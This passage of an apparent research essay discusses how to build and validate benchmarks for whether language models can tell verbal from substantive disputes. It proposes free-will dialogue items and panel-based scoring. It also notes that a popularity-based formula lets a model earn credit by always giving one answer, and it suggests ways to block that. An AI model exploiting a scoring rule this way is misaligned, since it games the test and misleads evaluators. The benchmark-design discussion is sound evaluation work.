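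Even if each type made up the same share of the planted cases as of the real ones, that would not show that the two sets are alike. The types describe what people differ about, but not how much evidence of the difference appears in the transcript or how much trouble it causes. The engineer who takes "Torch" to mean PyTorch loses a week. Two colleagues who disagree about whether a "draft" needs a bibliography also have a definitional mismatch, but they will find out as soon as one of them opens the file. A test full of cases like "Torch" would have the same figures in the table as one full of cases like "draft", but a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

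The planted cases are also closer together. One dialogue has four mismatches within twelve turns, while the models found about five distinct disagreements per meeting in roughly half an hour of talk.

Moreover, a real disagreement was counted only if a model had asked about it. IoA-Prober-8B, which supplied 52 of the 116 cases, had learned what to ask by practising on planted mismatches, so it was probably more likely to find real disagreements that resembled them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planting limits a test to mismatches that an author can specify in advance, while misunderstandings in a long project may build up over several meetings.

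A better comparison would mix real and planted transcripts and ask people who know the field to pick out the planted mismatches. Outsiders can't do this with the 18 meetings, because the participants kept the transcripts to themselves to protect their privacy.

### Words that people question openly

Garí Soler and colleagues used a collection of 404 negotiations over the meaning of words, which is the closest thing to a set of real cases with expert diagnoses. Two experts labelled the conversations, separating people who hadn't understood a word from people who disagreed about what it should mean or how someone had used it. Their labels matched for an estimated 86% to 96% of the cases both had read.

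Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues report in *Le corpus NeWMe* that failures to understand a word are more common in speech, while disagreements about meaning dominate in online debates. Phone calls would therefore be a poor place for a tester to look for disputes about meaning.

The experts also found 203 cases, about a third of the total, in which someone questioned a word to start such a negotiation but nobody took it up.

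However, the collection contains only conversations in which somebody questioned a word in a recognisable way, such as "What do you mean by ...?" Anna and Ben never do that, so a search for such phrases would miss their dispute. The collection is more useful for studying how people repair a difference in meaning than for estimating how often they overlook one.

### Disagreements between models and a database

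Allen and Groth compared nine language models with the database Wikidata on 250 statements. GPT-4o judged that, on average, a model disagreed with Wikidata about the meaning of a term in 9.7% of them. No person checked these judgments, and the comparison dates from July 2024, so all the models are now old.

The detailed results give some reason to doubt them. The models wrongly rejected 24.6% of the statements on average, and GPT-4o attributed about two in five of these rejections to meaning. In general, the more statements a model rejected, the more disagreements about meaning it appeared to have. GPT-4o attributed ten of its own 26 rejections to meaning, and 66 of the 126 by the small model Mistral-7B. GPT-4o may have counted some ordinary mistakes as differences in meaning, which is a simpler explanation than Mistral-7B having its own understanding of a great many terms.

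Another of their examples is as unclear as the one about chocolate. According to the text the models received, Mary II replaced her father, James II, on the English throne. Claude 3 Haiku still rejected the statement that Mary "followed" James, reasoning that because she had replaced him, she had not succeeded him directly. The model may have been using "followed by" in a special sense, or it may just have reasoned badly. A tester can't ask Wikidata a probe question, so this case is harder to clear up than the one with Anna and Ben.

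Allen and Groth see their experiment only as a reason to build a proper benchmark. It would need the human annotators they call for and a measure of how often those annotators give the same answer. They would also use several databases on different subjects, supply the context of each statement, and include statements whose truth changes over time. They planned to show people a statement and ask whether they disagreed with it and, if so, whether they disputed the facts or the meaning of a term. Most of the benchmark's requirements would also suit a collection of real disputes.

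### Scientists who compared their definitions

Scientists with rival theories are more like philosophers, because they are experts who have often argued in print for years. In a generative adversarial collaboration, such opponents form a team to work out exactly what they disagree about and how to settle it. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 of these teams, which a computational neuroscience conference brought together over four years. The teams started with a workshop of three to four hours, and the organisers encouraged them to keep talking afterwards and write a joint paper.

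Differences in meaning came up often. A team might discover that its two sides used "representation" or "generalization" in fundamentally different senses, and that this explained most of their disagreement. For some teams, the controversy largely disappeared, though Blohm and colleagues think such cases are less common. Other teams made progress only after breaking the key term down into more precise ones, much as Chalmers's method of elimination requires. This sometimes settled part of the disagreement, and even when it didn't, the discussion became more productive.

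These results help answer the objection that careful writers who know each other's work are unlikely to talk past each other. Some of these scientists evidently did, although they were experts in the same field. Blohm and colleagues add that differences in meaning are much harder to discover through published papers than in a workshop, and philosophers also conduct many of their disputes in print.

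Blohm and colleagues give no counts, so their "rarer" cases could be one in three or one in ten. Their programme may also have excluded some verbal disputes, because a committee checked that each proposal described a clear controversy. Still, their account suggests that disputes between experts are more often partly verbal than wholly verbal. A test that offers only the answers "verbal" and "substantive" would lack a correct answer for many of these disputes.

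### The missing collection of philosophical disputes

Nobody appears to have published a set of real philosophical disputes with expert diagnoses. The figures from meetings are shares of hidden disagreements, and those from databases are shares of database statements, so they don't measure how often philosophical disputes are verbal and can't replace such a set.

Such a set would need passages from both sides of each dispute. Several philosophers would read them independently and write down whether the dispute is verbal, which word is responsible, and what the parties still disagree about without that word. They would often give different answers, as Hirsch and Sider do about the dispute over whether there are tables. The set could still be useful if it recorded each diagnosis and the reasons for it. If nine out of ten philosophers agree on a diagnosis, a model that gives a different one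 is probably wrong. If they split evenly, the tester can't mark either answer wrong, but can still check whether some of the philosophers gave the same reasons as the model.

The majority's diagnosis would depend on who was asked, so the panel should include people who share Hirsch's views and people who share Sider's, and the tester should report scores against each group separately.

Adversarial collaborations could provide diagnoses from the opponents themselves, who know most about what they meant. If opponents write a joint paper explaining which of their disagreements came from terminology, a tester could give a model only what the two sides had published beforehand and compare its diagnosis with theirs. The teams that Blohm and colleagues describe study the brain, so philosophers would have to organise their own collaborations. A model may also have read a joint paper during training,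 so the tester should use joint papers published after the model's training data ends.

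## Writing items closer to philosophical disputes

Nobody has published a set of philosophical disputes with expert diagnoses, so a tester can make planted disputes more like philosophy and ask philosophers to label some real ones. Free will is a good subject to start with, because Chalmers has suggested how two arguments about it can look the same but differ underneath.

### One argument about free will, written twice

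Rosa steals a bicycle. She wants it and nobody forces her, but events before her birth determined that she would take it. Two philosophers, Clara and Felix, accept all of this and argue about whether she acted freely.

Both versions of the dialogue begin the same way. "Rosa took it freely," says Clara. "She did what she wanted." "She wasn't free," says Felix. "Everything that made her do it happened before she was born." Clara replies, "I know it did. She still did what she wanted." "She did," says Felix, "but the choice didn't start with her."

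Clara relies on what Chalmers calls freedom₁, the ability to do what one wants. Felix relies on freedom₂, the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They agree that Rosa had freedom₁ and lacked freedom₂.

In the verbal version, this is what each of them means by "free". Clara goes on, "She should give it back and apologise, but she doesn't deserve to suffer for it." "I agree," says Felix. "Even if she did deserve it, I wouldn't call her free." They add in their notes that freedom₁ has some value and that freedom₂ would have more. Once they separate the two senses, they agree on everything.

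In the substantive version, Clara says, "She should give it back and apologise, and she deserves to suffer for it." Felix replies, "She doesn't deserve that. If she did, I'd call her free." Both now use "free" for whatever control over an action makes a person deserve punishment for it. Freedom₁ and freedom₂ are their rival theories of that control. Distinguishing freedom₁ from freedom₂ makes their disagreement clearer but doesn't end it.

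| | Verbal version | Substantive version |
|---|---|---|
| What "free" means | Clara: able to do what one wants. Felix: the ultimate source of one's choices | Both: having the control that makes punishment deserved |
| Does Rosa deserve to suffer? | Both: no | Clara: yes. Felix: no |
| Residual dispute | None | Whether freedom₁ is enough for moral responsibility |
| Pair that may fit, according to Chalmers | J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom | P.F. Strawson and Galen Strawson |

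The last row is Chalmers's reading, from a footnote where he says only that the diagnoses "might apply". An answer key for passages by these four philosophers therefore shouldn't treat it as settled.

Felix's final remark is essential because without it, the substantive dialogue would also fit a story in which he and Clara mean different things by "free" and separately disagree about punishment. In that story, convincing Felix that Rosa deserves to suffer wouldn't make him call her free, so by Chalmers's rule their disagreement about punishment wouldn't be part of the dispute about freedom.

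A model may repeat from its training data that free will disputes are about moral responsibility, whatever the dialogue contains. A third version of the dialogue can detect this. In it, Clara and Felix could agree about what Rosa deserves but disagree about whether she could have left the bicycle where it was. Chalmers thinks that for some philosophers, such as John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen, the underlying question is whether a person could have done otherwise.

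### Verdicts in place of definitions

Clara and Felix come close to stating what they mean, which many philosophers can't do for the words they argue about. An author can instead give each of them a pattern of verdicts:

| Case | Clara | Felix |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa takes a bicycle because she wants it, and earlier events fixed her choice | Free | Not free |
| A prisoner is the ultimate source of her decision to leave, but the door is locked | Not free | Free |
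| A walker is the ultimate source of his decision to go home, and he goes | Free | Free |
| A kleptomaniac steals because of an urge that he wishes he didn't have, and earlier events fixed the urge | Undecided | Not free |

The prisoner shows that Felix isn't just stricter than Clara. Clara's indecision about the kleptomaniac is realistic for someone who has never defined "free".

When the answer key has no definitions, the tester can ask the model to predict verdicts on a new case. In one such case, a swimmer is the ultimate source of her decision to swim ashore, but the current is too strong for her. A model that has understood the pattern will predict that Felix calls her free and Clara doesn't.

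### Parties who argue back

Philosophers often appeal to how people talk. Clara might say, "Ask anyone. That's what 'free' means." If she and Felix both defer to ordinary usage, a survey can settle who is right about the word.

It settles little else. Chalmers accepts that if the ordinary word "free" turned out to mean freedom₁, this would give freedom₁ some extra interest and might be evidence that it is the kind we value. But it would still be an open question whether freedom₁ is valuable and what role it should play in our moral judgments. A model that uses a dictionary to decide whether Rosa deserves to suffer should therefore get no credit for the repair.

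A more realistic test also needs many partly verbal disputes. Blohm and colleagues' account of scientists' disagreements suggests that these are more common among experts than wholly verbal ones. A writer can create one by starting from the verbal version and having Clara believe that earlier events left Rosa's choice open and that Rosa was its ultimate source. Instead of "I know it did", Clara says, "I doubt that. In any case, she did what she wanted." She and Felix will agree if he adopts her sense of "free", but if she adopts his, they will still disagree about where Rosa's choice came from.

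Real disputants may also reject the diagnosis, as one or two of James's campers did. To test how a model handles this, the author can show it only the shared opening of the dialogue, which fits both versions. Once the model has distinguished the two senses, Felix gives one of these scripted replies:

| Felix's reply | A good response |
|---|---|
| "But only freedom₂ is *really* freedom." | Ask what else depends on which of them is really freedom |
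| "Most people use the word as I do." | Treat this as a question about usage, and suggest how to check it |
| "Only freedom₂ could make her deserve punishment, and Clara thinks freedom₁ is enough." | Say that they have a substantive dispute about moral responsibility |

The last reply gives the model new evidence, so the model should change its diagnosis. The first reply adds no evidence, although some philosophers do insist that they are studying a thing and not a concept. Ruth Millikan says this about meaning, and Hilary Kornblith about knowledge. Chalmers thinks they would make their point better by saying what they want meaning or knowledge to explain. Whoever is right, it is sensible to ask what depends on the answer, so the answer key can require the model to ask this without requiring it to insist that the dispute is verbal.

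Finally, an item can use a term that may have no simpler restatement. The substantive version already does this with moral responsibility, which Chalmers thinks is the basic concept behind some disputes about free will. If every moral word is banned, Clara and Felix may be unable to state their disagreement, and a model that applies the method of elimination mechanically will then classify it as verbal.

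It helps to pair this item with one about "physicalism", where Chalmers would take the same silence as evidence of a verbal dispute. But he admits he has no conclusive argument against the view that no concepts are basic in this way and words just form a web. The item's author therefore shouldn't be the only person who chooses its label.

### Using models to write or play the philosophers

Writing such items by hand is slow, so an author may want a model to invent the cases or to speak for Clara and Felix. Two recent studies show what can go wrong.

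In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play a game that philosophy students play for fun. One player defines a concept, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and the definition then has to be repaired. The 20 concepts included friend, game and lying. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 produced in the early rounds. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus, acting as a judge, accepted 60%.

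According to the published counts of disagreements, human raters accepted about 47% of the counterexamples that Opus accepted and only 10% of those it rejected. An author could therefore use a model to discard bad cases but would still have to check the ones it kept.

Those checks can also reveal ambiguities in a definition. One definition of accusing was "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample, and one thought the definition handled it. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong. An assigned definition in a planted dispute could have the same kind of unnoticed ambiguity.

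When three models took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%. Drucker and Mahowald note that many repairs just added exceptions to a list. An author should therefore use a model's earliest cases and not ask it to keep improving Felix's definition, or Felix will end up with a view that no philosopher would hold. These models are no longer the latest, and nobody had people play the same game for comparison.

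Another risk is that models playing philosophers may give less varied answers than real philosophers do. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the career details of 277 real philosophers, such as where they studied and what they specialised in. The models answered 100 survey questions as each philosopher. The real philosophers' answers to a question had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers.

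The models also tied philosophers' views closely to their specialisms. When GPT-5.1 played the philosophers, specialising in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with holding a biological view of personal identity. Among the 277 real philosophers, the strongest correlation between a specialism and a view was 0.57. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played them, specialising in the philosophy of religion had a correlation of 0.71 with libertarianism about free will, the view that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Stereotypes are sometimes accurate, and in a larger survey 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted theism.

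The difference in variety may be partly due to the method. Shi and Haupt set the models to give their single most likely answer, so a model that correctly judged that 60% of philosophers with a certain background accept a view would simulate all of them as accepting it. The real philosophers also skipped 81% of the questions, far more than the models did. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in simulated members of the public, whose answers had only about a quarter of the spread found in the World Values Survey.

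The author decides what Clara and Felix believe, so a planted dispute doesn't need hundreds of varied philosophers. But if the notes describe Felix as a philosopher of religion and don't mention punishment, a model may fill the gap with a stereotype and create an unplanned disagreement. The notes should therefore leave out careers and specify every belief that bears on the dispute.

The author should also check those beliefs in combination. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) cites a warning from Park and colleagues that a model can predict people's individual answers well and still misrepresent how their attitudes are related. Felix might sound right about both freedom and punishment but connect the two in a way that belongs to the other version. Training on real answers may not fix such problems. When Shi and Haupt trained a small model on an earlier survey,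 the correlations between its answers became more realistic overall, but it gave every philosopher the same answer on 15 questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether having different models play Clara and Felix would keep them distinct. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports a 2026 experiment on groups of agents generating ideas. Mixing models increased diversity by 34% and 15% in two kinds of group where some members had more authority, but not in groups of equals, which Clara and Felix resemble more closely.

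### Labels from several philosophers

For disputes that have no certain answer, the tester needs independent diagnoses from several philosophers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for collecting them. It contains ratings of 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. The ratings don't cover whether disputes are verbal, but they too had to be made without agreed answers.

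Six people rated a sample of 52 critiques without seeing each other's ratings. Four rated every critique, and two rated only some. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Raters could change a rating because of an argument, but not just because others disagreed, and the original ratings stayed on record. On the critiques that all six had rated, their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.06 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their final ratings by 0.04 to 0.07.

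Differences of interpretation were among the most common causes of large disagreements between raters. In one case, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible at the end. Philosophers who diagnose a dispute may likewise read it differently, so they should write down what they take each party to mean before they label the dispute.

The tester should report how often the philosophers agreed before any discussion, because discussion can lead people to agree on a wrong answer. Agreement may be low. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, chance-corrected agreement between pairs of human raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. If philosophers agree as little when they diagnose disputes, one philosopher's label is weak evidence by itself.

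Medicine has a way of scoring answers against a divided panel. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe a test of how doctors reason about ambiguous cases. According to *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, the usual credit for an answer is

credit = panel members who gave that answer / panel members who gave the most common answer

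Suppose six of ten philosophers call a dispute verbal, three call it partly verbal and one calls it substantive. A model would earn 1 for answering "verbal", 0.5 for "partly verbal" and about 0.17 for "substantive". The people who label the items shouldn't be the ones who chose them. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes a test of this kind in which the answers came from 13 geriatricians who hadn't helped write the cases. It also notes that the scores measure agreement with expert opinion, not with an independent standard.

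The formula rewards popular answers, whatever the reasons for them. If three in ten philosophers usually choose "partly verbal", a model can earn half marks by always giving that answer. A minority diagnosis should therefore earn credit, possibly full credit, only when the model supports it with a good reason. Philosophers who disagree with the diagnosis can judge the reason. This is realistic, because Cooper and colleagues found that people who disagreed about a critique's conclusion could still largely agree on how strong the critique was.

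A stricter policy is to drop the items on which experts disagree. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes an admissions test that kept only items with at least 70% agreement, which removed 176 of 588. In philosophy, this would probably remove the disputes that matter most. It would be better to keep all the items and report scores separately for those above and below 70%.

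### Whether success on planted items carries over

Nobody appears to have checked whether models that do better on planted disputes also do better on the expert-labelled ones. The simplest check is to run many models on both sets and calculate the correlation between their scores. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) made a similar comparison, using the average scores of 30 models on two separate groups of cancer patients. That study used a measure that requires the scores themselves to match. An ordinary correlation is more suitable for disputes, because the expert-labelled set may be harder for every model.

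A correlation of 0.6 among ten models is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to 0.89. With 30 models, the range is 0.31 to 0.79, but it should be wider because models from the same company are not independent.

Even a high correlation could come from general ability. When Cooper and colleagues had models rate the critiques, the models' ranking broadly matched their ranking on other benchmarks. A stronger model will probably do better on both sets of disputes, as it would on a mathematics test. A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for this:

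r(P,E | G) = (r(P,E) − r(P,G) × r(E,G)) / √((1 − r(P,G)²)(1 − r(E,G)²))

Let P be the score on planted disputes, E the score on expert-labelled ones, and G a measure of general ability. Suppose P and E correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with G at 0.85. The partial correlation between P and E, controlling for G, is then only 0.28, which could easily be due to chance with 30 models.

However, models with greater general ability don't always score higher against a panel. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which gave models a script concordance test, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although it had done better on other medical benchmarks. If models rank differently on planted and expert-labelled disputes, the scoring method could be the cause. The tester can check this by scoring some planted disputes against a panel too.

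Training gives a more direct check because it keeps the underlying model the same. The tester trains one copy of the model on planted disputes and another on an equal amount of unrelated reading tasks, then compares them on the expert-labelled disputes. Liu and colleagues' IoA-Prober-8B is encouraging because it learned from planted conversations and then found disagreements in real meetings. But its task was to find disagreements that people had overlooked, so its success doesn't show that the same training would help with philosophical arguments.

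The tester can also compare how well scores on each kind of planted item predict scores on the expert-labelled set. If the free will disputes predict them better than simple disputes like the one about Sue's timetable, the free will disputes are worth the extra work of writing. If both kinds predict equally well, the simple disputes are enough.
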